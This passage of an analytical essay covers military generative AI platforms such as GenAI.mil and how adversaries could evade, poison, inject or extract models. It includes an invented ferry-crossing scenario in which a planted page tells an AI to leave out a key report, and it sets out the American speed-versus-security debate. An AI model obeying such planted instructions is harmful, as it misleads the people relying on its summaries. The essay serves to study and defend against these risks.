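# Military generative AI and adversaries who learn to evade or manipulate it

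## What generative AI armed forces use, and how an adversary could get round it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Armed forces have started to use it for paperwork, for sifting intelligence and for planning. The United States has the fullest public record of this use. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used its in-house service, GenAI.mil, by late September 2026.

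Military equipment has to work against people who study it and want it to fail. Armed forces responded to radar with jamming and to aerial photography with dummy tanks. A headquarters that relies on a language model gives its enemy a similar reason to learn to mislead the model, and Chinese military writers already discuss an opponent's AI as a target for deception. People who work on the subject disagree about how worrying this is. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the aim was to "deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt". That assumes the United States will stay ahead, which it may not. The counter-adaptation problem is that every fix to a military tool prompts the adversary to adapt again, so the tool's value depends on which side adapts faster.

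### Language models, retrieval and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In training, the software predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make later predictions slightly more accurate. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this process rewards text that reads plausibly or that people approve of, which can include false statements. Vincent describes the output as "convincing but not always correct".

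A language model receives all its input as a single run of text, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any document the user attaches. Developers train models to give the developer's and user's words priority over text in a document. This matters for security because that priority is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

On its own, a model can draw only on its training text and what the user types. Military users mostly want answers about documents that were never in the training text, so builders add retrieval. Software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026).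 The Army's Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for recruiters, is a smaller example. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes how the chatbot draws on a curated set of approved Army processes to tell a recruiter, for instance, which waiver an applicant needs.

Both of those collections consist of the department's own documents, so an outsider would struggle to add a page to them. An enemy can write material for a collection that takes in foreign news, social media or captured documents. Within the department, there is pressure to widen collections. Andrew Mapes, the office's principal deputy, said in October that GenAI.mil exists to bring models to data that people already hold, and that leaders expect every component to share its data. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports 800 data sources in the office's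 programme.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps and can use software tools. Most military agents do routine work. Google Cloud, which supplies the Agent Designer tool on GenAI.mil, gives examples of agents that draft meeting notes and award submissions or break a project into a checklist. Army Cyber Command has more ambitious uses. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that it was giving agents roles in defending and attacking networks. For now a person checks all of their work, and the command decides week by week which tasks an agent may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). That review matters because a misled agent can take actions with its tools as well as produce bad text.

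### The older kind of military AI

A recognition system classifies or locates things in sensor data, such as vehicles in drone footage, and is usually not generative. The Pentagon's best-known one began in 2017 as Project Maven. The fullest official account of its origins is the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley, 2026). He says analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's engineers thought computer vision models could scan the feeds and alert an analyst whenever an object of interest appeared. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a shared workspace for commanders and targeting staff. Stanley says it and a companion data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against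 Iran. He also describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds", then says on the next page that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. It is unclear whether these are the same measurement, so his claims about speed need some care.

A recognition system chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as truck, tank or nothing, and an analyst can check its choice by looking at the same picture. A language model answers open questions in prose. To check its summary of forty reports, someone has to read a good part of them, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. An adversary also has to fool the two systems differently, by altering shapes, colours or signals for a recognition system and words for a language model. In public debate, people often confuse the two, citing Maven's record in Iran as proof that chatbots work in war, or an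 experiment with a fooled camera as proof that they don't. Both conclusions need more evidence.

The boundary is becoming less clear in practice. Capt. Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that sends engineers to live with units and build tools for them. He said in November 2026 that his team builds on GenAI.mil, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, according to MeriTalk. In this way, a vehicle count from a recognition system can become one of many lines of text that a language model summarizes.

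### From trial chatbots to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's first generative tools were small. In 2023 and 2024, a study group called Task Force Lima considered where the technology might be worth its risks. Meanwhile, the services experimented with chatbots, including NIPRGPT from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's CamoGPT, and a commercial product, AskSage. DefenseScoop, a trade news site that covers the Pentagon, described them as purpose-built for military data, some of it classified. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that his superior, Emil Michael, gave the same figure for December 2025, almost a year later.

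GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, though only Congress can officially change the name, and documents of the period use both.) Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the whole workforce a message telling them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (reproduced in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A week after the launch, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had yet to release comprehensive guides or formal training. By May 2026, on Stanley's figures, the platform had 1.2 million users and had delivered training to a little over 30,000 people, about one in forty. Recorded lessons are open to everyone, so the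 share who have had some instruction may be higher.

The armed forces quickly moved from trial chatbots to GenAI.mil. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force, the Space Force and the Marine Corps made it their standard tool in January 2026, and that the Air Force department said it was phasing out NIPRGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT, after months of security testing, and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was never added. The company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. According to Vincent, the department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled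 the designation illegal.

The Impact Level that the department assigns to a cloud service determines which models may run there. All three models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their AI on those networks. Oracle joined a few hours after the first press release, so some accounts list seven firms and others eight (Breaking Defense, 2026).

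Indirect but solid evidence shows that generative models were in classified use before those agreements took full effect. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, which implies that some of that work already used them. Mazol said the same month that the department would extend frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, the compartments with the tightest restrictions.

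The official user counts are inconsistent. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed one million users two months after launch. In June, Michael spoke of one and a half million people "using AI every day". Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total close to 1.7 million at the start of July. Mazol gave the same total on 22 September and estimated daily or near-daily users at about half a million, a third of Michael's figure. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, then reported that weekly figure as a claim from the Pentagon's top AI officer. It is higher than Mazol's cumulative total, so either his number was out of date or the two men were counting different things. Half a million is probably the best guide to how many people depend on the tool, because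 it is meant to exclude those who logged in only once, but it is an estimate an official gave at a conference.

Counts of agents vary even more. An official said in April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000, and his office wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in late June. Part of the gap may be because staff didn't deploy every agent they built. The counts don't distinguish agents that a whole division uses from those that one person made and abandoned.

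US federal documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order told agencies to change the term. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continue as before and that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

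### What the department has confirmed

Office work is the best documented use. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for its version of ChatGPT, all of them unclassified and heavy on documents. Officials often mention the reports that Congress requires. One said that a short-staffed team, told to do its best with GenAI.mil, came back a week later with what it considered its best report in five years. Collins repeats the story, but nobody outside the team has assessed the claim. Mistakes in office work can still be serious, for example if they reveal a secret to people who shouldn't see it. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

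The department has confirmed little about its use of generative AI for intelligence analysis beyond the purpose. In a letter pressing the Pentagon on these contracts, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the department's stated aims for the classified networks, which are to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". That language covers anything from translating an intercept to recommending a strike. When DefenseScoop asked about real cases, it found the department "broadly unforthcoming", even about the unclassified platform.

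Planning support falls in between. Stanley described agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, a decision tool for supply and risk at Indo-Pacific Command, and a project with European Command to use agents in decision-making and routine processes. Hetrick's task force has placed people with the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps. These examples show that the tools have reached operational headquarters, but not how much weight commanders give to their output.

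The AI confirmed to be used with weapons is mostly of the older kind, or of a kind the department does not specify. Stanley's statement covers Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous drone swarms, but does not mention a language model in it. OpenAI says that its contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the company's own account, and the limits it describes would still allow a model to summarise the intelligence that a person uses to decide whether to fire. If a misled language model can cause a wrong strike, it would most likely do so by misinforming that person.

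### Four ways in

The usual terms for attacks on AI come from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published it in January 2024 and finalised it in 2025, with a rewritten section on generative AI and an index of attacks. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, written with industry and academia. Four of its terms recur throughout the military debate.

*Evasion* means changing the input to a deployed model, without altering the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. The textbook example is altering a vehicle's appearance so that a recognition system misses it. An adversary can do the same with text by wording a message so that an automated filter misses it.

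*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model learns from or consults so that it later behaves wrongly. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, possibly years before anyone notices. If a system uses retrieval, an attacker can plant false material in the collection it searches without changing the model.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and source material as a single run of text, as described earlier, and it has no close equivalent in a system that only labels pictures. An adversary can use a planted document for poisoning, by including a false statement that the model repeats, or for injection, by including a command that the model obeys.

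*Model extraction* means learning a model's workings or contents by querying it or capturing a copy. This knowledge makes the other three attacks easier to prepare, but extraction does not itself cause the model to give wrong answers.

### One summary, from source to commander

An invented case shows where each of these could enter. A division headquarters wants to know every morning whether the enemy still uses a certain ferry crossing. Drones photograph the crossing overnight and a recognition system counts the vehicles. Translated intercepts, reports from an allied unit, local news and public social media posts go into a searchable store. At five o'clock a language model retrieves the material relevant to the crossing and drafts a half-page summary. An analyst reads and corrects the draft, then sends it to the commander, who reads it at six.

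The first opportunity for evasion is at the camera. An enemy can change how its lorries look from above so that the system counts four when there are thirty. The language model then receives the words "four vehicles" rather than the picture, and those words look as reliable as a correct count would.

Poisoning targets the store of documents. For some weeks the enemy has been placing false reports in local media that the ferry has broken down. This is old-fashioned disinformation, except that it no longer has to persuade a human reader. It only has to turn up in a search for the crossing. If several versions appear on different sites, the model may treat them as independent confirmation.

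Injection takes effect at the drafting step. One of the retrieved pages contains a note, addressed to any AI system that processes the page, that the crossing is not worth mentioning. If the model complies, it leaves the one honest report of heavy traffic out of the summary. The omission is hard to spot because the analyst would have to know what the summary should have included.

Extraction took place long before that morning. Perhaps the enemy captured a computer from a forward unit and tested its planted stories on the model inside. This is plausible because Stanley told Congress that the department will send self-contained "data centers in a box" to the front, some small enough for a backpack, and equipment near the front is sometimes captured. The enemy may also learn more from a captured box than its files state. In a logistics example from a security executive, reported by MeriTalk,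 a system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records can identify which units are about to run into trouble, though no single record contains that assessment. An enemy who captures nothing can still practise on the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, which are at least related to the military ones. How far such practice carries over to a defended military system is a contested empirical question.

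By six o'clock the undercount, the false stories and the missing report have become one smooth paragraph: traffic at the crossing has fallen, probably because the ferry is out of service. The commander moves a reserve elsewhere. The analyst was the last safeguard, but people who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The undercount alone might be enough to mislead the commander if nobody goes back to the pictures, though the whole scheme could fail if someone asks a single sceptical question about the ferry.

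### Ordinary error, sabotage and the enemy's own AI

The same wrong paragraph could appear with no enemy involved. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Satu Johansson and Taneli Riihonen of Tampere University in Finland questioned Microsoft Copilot at length about military uses of language models. When they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot made different suggestions for no apparent reason, an inconsistency they consider a major concern for any military application. They also found that it summarised a handbook and a mission report well. Their version ran on GPT-4 Turbo, several generations behind the models now on GenAI.mil, so the study is a poor guide to how often current systems go wrong, though it still illustrates how errors can arise without an adversary.

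Error and sabotage may look the same to a commander, but they call for different evidence. A tester can estimate the ordinary error rate by running the tool on a representative sample of normal documents. An adversary looks for the rare input that makes the tool fail and sends it when it matters, so a tool that is right 99 times in 100 on the sample may be wrong every time on the inputs an adversary chooses. A low error rate in the office is evidence that the tool is useful there, but only weak evidence of how it will perform against an adversary.

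An enemy's own use of AI is a separate subject. In November 2026 Russia's deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, told the newspaper *Kommersant* that more than 2,000 of the ministry's staff, in over 35 central command bodies, had access to its own language model. They use it to search and summarise legislation, and the ministry plans to connect it to its internal orders and manuals, Inc. Russia reported. The model may make Russian staff work faster, but it would affect an American system only if Russia used such a model to write false news stories that ended up in an American document store.

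The most direct option is to attack the infrastructure that AI runs on. In the first days of Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Such strikes are a form of counter-AI, military activity meant to mislead, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI. Stanley told Congress that adversaries see control over the means of producing AI as their only way to compete. Staff who lose an AI tool to a strike know it is gone and can go back to reading the reports themselves, whereas the division at the ferry crossing does not know that anything is wrong.

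## Adopt quickly or secure first: the two cases in the American debate

Few people in the American debate oppose military use of generative AI. The dispute is over whether to adopt it quickly or secure it first. The officials who run the programmes want staff to use the models now and expect to fix problems as they appear. Their critics want an independent party to look for problems first, at least where a wrong answer could kill people.

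Many of the critics like the technology. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes a detailed case for testing first, but it also says the Pentagon was right to clear away many of its old rules and should have done it sooner. Jordan Kane spent nine years at the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Some of the doubt comes from inside the Army. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at the West Point military academy, urges officers to lead the AI transformation but warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

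### What the January 2026 strategy ordered

Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and promoted it in a speech at SpaceX's Texas site three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026) tells every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". It calls for each new frontier model to reach military users within 30 days of its public release, and it makes a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for future purchases. The "blockers" it lists for elimination include test and evaluation and the authority to operate (ATO), the formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run on a network. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law.

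Hegseth's central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which usually means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. A model that obeys an enemy's planted instruction is misaligned in that sense, so Hegseth may be accepting the risk of manipulation as well as the risk of ordinary faults. It is hard to tell, because the unclassified text never discusses attacks on the department's own models, although the classified annex may.

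The strategy also redefines "responsible AI". Under that heading, the memorandum rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It gives the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts. In his speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI more broadly, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely" and within the law, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His definition includes security, but the memorandum's paragraph on responsible AI sets no benchmark for it. A test for political slant would not measure security well, since a model could pass it and still repeat a false report.

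### The case for speed, with the replies

The argument for adopting quickly starts with what rivals are doing. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out much of it in a conversation on 12 June 2026, published in the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said that adversaries already use AI and take more risks with it. China's leaders have removed many of their generals, and Michael thinks they might let AI replace human judgement because they don't trust the officers who remain. He gave no example of this happening.

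Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, made a related argument in September in response to calls for AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Testing a model before the military deploys it is a much smaller request, and Kane and Chaudhry say their proposals would not slow the department's priority projects.

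They also dispute what the race is about, arguing that how widely a military can use a capability matters more than being first to field the most advanced system. Michael's own example gives some support to caution. If Chinese commanders did hand their judgement to a machine, they would be easier to fool, which is a reason for Americans to avoid the same mistake. Stanley added that the US technology sector is ahead and will remain so. A lead that secure would leave time for testing, though he could reply that it is secure only because nobody has slowed down.

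The next premise is that use reveals weaknesses that study misses. In its memorandum, the Department of War wants operators to have new tools and to give feedback "within days not years", and it treats failure as a way to learn faster. The argument is convincing for ordinary faults, because a few dozen testers will never think of everything that half a million people ask a chatbot to do.

The case for adopting quickly is less convincing when the risk is sabotage. In a 2025 essay for The Cipher Brief, a former official who led digital transformation at the CIA argues that a manipulated AI system works normally in most circumstances. Users can report only the failures they see, so months of trouble-free office work would not reveal whether an enemy had found a weakness.

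Kane and Chaudhry's main historical example is the Patriot air defence system. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry present this as a warning about systems whose possible failures nobody has identified. But they also say that Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case is awkward for both sides, because testing had missed a problem that came to light only when people were killed in combat.

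Supporters of speed also see frequent updates as protection. The memorandum refers to "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". An enemy who has spent weeks finding wording that misleads one version of a model may have to start again when the next version arrives, whereas slow approval leaves old weaknesses in place. *The Asymmetric Edge* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) reports Michael's example of drone manufacturers. Under the old purchasing system, they had little reason to improve an approved drone, because a change could trigger recertification and they could lose their place on the approved list. Michael hopes to cut accreditation time by about 90 per cent.

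The critics accept part of this. Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorization to operate (ATO) can take twelve to eighteen months, by which time the version the reviewers examined is often obsolete. But they worry that an update also makes earlier test results obsolete. The new model may have lost an old weakness and gained another, and nobody knows until someone tests it again.

*GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), celebrates Google's release of Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplies GenAI.mil, so his employer gains from rapid adoption. He expects same-day releases to become normal. Military users would then no longer have to work with old software, but foreign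 intelligence services could begin studying the public version on the day that American staff began to rely on the related military version. If the military release took the full 30 days that the strategy allows, those services could have a month's head start.

Switching to a new model does not remove any false reports that an enemy has planted in the documents it searches. The new model may be better at spotting them, and testers could check whether it is.

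At the same Hudson event, Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin described how testing and speed might support each other. He recalled working on a Pentagon research programme for radar countermeasures that could adapt to an enemy. The team treated it as a problem of algorithms for about two years before realising that they had to build a way to measure whether the system had adapted, and that this was central to the work. The same reasoning would apply to a language model. A department that updates its model every month without measuring resistance to attack doesn't know whether the changes have made the enemy's job harder.

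The last premise is that commercial developers can repair models faster than the Pentagon can. Michael told the Hudson audience that for decades the best inventors have gone into industry, and that the department will not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a frontier model of its own. He also expects developers to take responsibility for what they release, and says in Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) that they must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons.

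The point about money and talent is hard to dispute, but a company can repair only the weaknesses it learns about. If a weakness also affects banks and software firms, many customers can report it. Michael says secret work runs in a cloud isolated from other systems, so if an enemy attacks a classified headquarters, the developer may not learn what went wrong unless the military notices and passes on the details. Kane and Chaudhry also object that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks. Even a vendor that is good at repairs may be reluctant to publicise how badly its product needs them.

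A new government review may help. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before release. Michael said that officials would look at how others might use such models to hurt the United States and how the United States might use them in defence. That mostly concerns what an adversary could do with a model. He didn't say that the review would also cover whether a hostile document can mislead the model.

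### The case for security first, with the replies

Critics of commercial models start with the training data. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, told DefenseScoop that operators don't know who wrote a commercial model's training text or whether an adversary influenced it (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*, 2025). He warned that a careless rollout would create "a new class of vulnerabilities". Saltsman founded EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models that can run without a cloud connection, so he has a commercial reason to raise doubts about Google's models. His premise is still sound, since researchers have poisoned models in experiments, but it is harder to establish what an enemy could do to a fielded model.

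An unnamed defence official made a more specific complaint in the same article. Earlier military chatbots searched collections that their users had put together. The official said that Gemini on GenAI.mil, as launched, drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". This default matters because anyone, including a foreign government, can publish a web page. Users could switch the feature off, but nobody had trained them to look for the setting. Google pointed the reporters to a document on how it curates the index of stored pages and didn't answer their detailed questions. The official's account dates from the platform's first days, and the default may have changed since.

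The best reply is that the Pentagon has no alternative to models trained on text it hasn't checked. A model of its own would also need far more text than its staff could read, and much of it would come from the same internet. The department could still control more tightly which documents a model consults. That would be cheaper than building a model, and the department could keep using commercial ones.

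Michael worries about suppliers too. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the AI portfolio, he found 25 pages of things that Anthropic's terms prohibited him from doing. At Hudson he described a company building in a guardrail that "stops working in a time of need and it puts real lives at risk". Like the critics, he worries that a commercial model might fail at the worst moment because of something the military didn't put there, but his concern is the supplier's intentions, while theirs is mostly an enemy's.

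His remedy, the "any lawful use" clause, removes restrictions that a supplier states openly, but it doesn't help anyone find a hidden weakness. Kane and Chaudhry think it could make matters worse, because the department now prefers vendors that impose fewer limits, yet it can't independently check what any of them deliver.

Another objection is that services using the same model share its weaknesses. The Department of War calls GenAI.mil its "unified environment" for AI. When each service had its own chatbot, an enemy who learned to mislead one had learned less about the others. Now the same discovery might work on staff in every service. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that mass adoption also makes leaks more likely, because each additional account, stored project and connection between systems gives a foreign intelligence service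 another possible way in. He thinks people will grow careless as the tool becomes routine, and notes that enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted documents on the forums of a video game, *War Thunder*, to win arguments about weapons.

Michael's answer is to use several suppliers. He told the Hudson audience that the department should never have been "single threaded" and that it will always have two or three providers, as GenAI.mil already does. The January strategy also requires systems with replaceable parts, so a unit can swap one component without rebuilding the rest. Another advantage, which critics tend to overlook, is that a repair to a shared platform reaches everyone at once.

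The protection from using three models depends on whether they fail in the same way. If a planted instruction works on Gemini but not on ChatGPT, comparing their answers could expose the problem. But all language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, so they may share some weaknesses. A false news story that misleads one may mislead all three. Using different suppliers also gives little protection if every model searches the same contaminated collection of documents.

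The critics' most troubling claim is that failures caused by an adversary may go unnoticed. The former CIA official argues that designers must build security in from the start, because defenders have to guard against every attack while an attacker needs only one flaw. The official writes that such attacks "are not theoretical" and that attackers have exploited some of these weaknesses, but doesn't name a case. The essay's military examples, a misled reconnaissance drone and a corrupted intelligence tool, are hypothetical. The essay is therefore better evidence of how an experienced insider thinks about the problem than of how often it occurs.

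A small accident shows how a failure can stay hidden. Joe Kochan, who runs the National Spectrum Consortium, a group of defence technology companies, told the Hudson audience that a government office had added a language model to its email system to improve security. The model was removing attachments from messages to him without the senders realising. This is one person's account of another organisation's software, and no enemy was involved. The staff could discover the fault by asking whether he had received the file, but a commander who receives a misleading summary has no equally obvious way to check it.

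Asked about risks, Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser. He said the department has policies against using a browser to look up things it doesn't want people to see, and that AI is "not that different". He was talking about average employees rather than combat staff. Even for them, the comparison covers only misuse by the user, while manipulation from outside can affect an employee who follows every rule. A browser also shows a page at its own address, whereas a model may blend that page with several others into one paragraph. Citations can help employees trace the sources if they open them.

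Michael defended the use of AI in combat by saying that people remain in charge. He said that specialists develop target lists "independently of AI" and that AI then helps to decide when to strike. Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Both accounts can be true only if "generate" means something weaker than it seems to, such as assembling candidates that specialists had already approved. The public record doesn't resolve this, though the answer greatly affects how much harm a misled model could do.

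Finally, critics say that a tool is hard to withdraw once work depends on it. Their best example comes from the Pentagon. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's recollection of the moment when defence leaders were shocked to realise how heavily they relied on Anthropic. The administration then announced a six-month phase-out in late February, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). By mid-June, Michael thought at least two-thirds of the work had moved to other providers, but the move was still unfinished in September.

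Both sides can cite this episode. The Pentagon replaced a supplier it had considered indispensable while fighting that supplier in court. But the switch took more than half a year, and the old model remained available in the meantime. If staff discovered during a battle that an enemy was manipulating their model, they would need a substitute within hours. If the weakness affected all language models, they would have to go back to working without one, and the Anthropic phase-out offers little evidence of whether they could.

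The strategy may deepen this dependence. It says that measures of usage and mission impact should be the main basis for deciding which AI efforts to give more money and which to retire. A popular tool with an undiscovered weakness would score well on usage and, until someone exploited the weakness, probably on mission impact too.

### Disagreements about fact and disagreements about risk

No amount of evidence would settle all of this dispute. Two officers could agree that an enemy has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting tomorrow's intelligence summary and still disagree about whether the hours the summary saves are worth that risk. When Hegseth says that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment, he is comparing the sizes of two dangers and also deciding how much of each to tolerate. The sizes are matters of fact, but the memorandum estimates neither. Elected and appointed officials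 are entitled to decide how much danger to tolerate, and they should answer for that decision.

His decision to treat delay in testing and approval as an operational risk is also reasonable, because soldiers can die from lacking a tool as well as from using a bad one. But delay is easy to measure, and the strategy orders monthly reports on deployment speed, with no comparable report on how well models resist manipulation. A manager who looks at the figures will therefore see the delays caused by caution much more clearly than the risks of haste.

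The two sides disagree less about particular uses than their slogans suggest. Michael distinguishes office staff from people at war. Kane and Chaudhry reserve their strictest demand for targeting, where they oppose using any model not yet shown to be accurate when compared with human analysts. Neither side would require a year of testing for a tool that writes job descriptions. The hard cases are intelligence summaries and draft plans, which look like office work but can inform a decision to attack.

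Kane and Chaudhry also separate two checks that the strategy lists together as blockers. The ATO process checks whether a system would endanger the network that hosts it, while a capability evaluation tests whether the system does what its vendor claims, and how it fails. They would speed up the ATO by granting provisional approval and monitoring the system continuously, but would allow no waivers of the capability evaluation. This division seems right to me, and Michael's complaints about accreditation are not an argument against it.

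It also leaves the practical problem of who would carry out the evaluation. They say Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the AI office's responsible AI unit has lost people too. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but by their account it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

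The department could show whether it has enough testers by publishing more, but it has recently published less. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in November that the renamed Super Intelligence Office listed only its two most senior leaders on its website, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. A former military official told her that without transparency there was a real risk of people misusing or misapplying AI. Secrecy can protect a system from enemies who want to study it, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the system has been tested well.

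### Four questions that evidence could answer

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether attacks work in the field. The case for security first is strongest if an enemy can mislead a defended military system without inside access. If attacks that succeed in a laboratory usually fail against real networks, filters and document stores, Michael's comparison with a browser looks more convincing.

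The case for speed also depends on the United States adapting faster than its opponents. Monthly model updates are a defence if an enemy takes three months to find a new way in, but much less of one if the enemy takes an afternoon or if the old method still works on the new model.

Both cases depend on how well human operators catch errors. Officials say operators will catch the errors that matter, while critics expect busy operators to trust fluent text. Experiments can measure how often operators notice manipulated output, and whether training or more time helps them notice more of it.

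The choice still depends on whether testing finds weaknesses before an enemy does. If it seldom does, a long review delays adoption and adds little safety, and the department would do better to limit what a misled model can affect. If hostile testing reliably exposes the worst faults within a few weeks, the department has little justification for skipping it.

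## The view that an enemy's AI is a target to be deceived

American officials mostly discuss manipulation as a risk to their own models, while Chinese military writers more often discuss manipulating an opponent's. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, regards enemy AI as a set of targets and has methods for attacking each. Peter Singer is a strategist at New America, a Washington think tank. The piece is an opinion article based on Chinese sources, written with Tye Graham for the trade news site Defense One. Older articles in PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper, support parts of it.

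### Data, algorithms and computing power

The three elements of this scheme appeared earlier as things the PLA wanted for itself. In February 2020 a writer in PLA Daily (2020) urged the force to build superior data, computing power and algorithms. He argued that earlier digital warfare had a human in the loop but the coming kind would have data in the loop, so the two sides would first fight over control of data. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, found that Chinese writers stressed the same three elements when they discussed "intelligent warfare", their term for war that relies on AI and autonomy. By May 2025, according to Singer and Graham, PLA Daily was presenting the three as things to attack in an opponent, preferably all at once.

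Action against data makes the machine detect or learn something false. The PLA's methods include junk data, corrupted examples and physical disguise. Coatings and emitters can give a vehicle the radar, heat, visual and even engine-vibration signatures of a different one. This is camouflage adapted to a machine that compares readings from several sensors. The disguises are a form of evasion, and the corrupted examples are data poisoning if a model learns from them.

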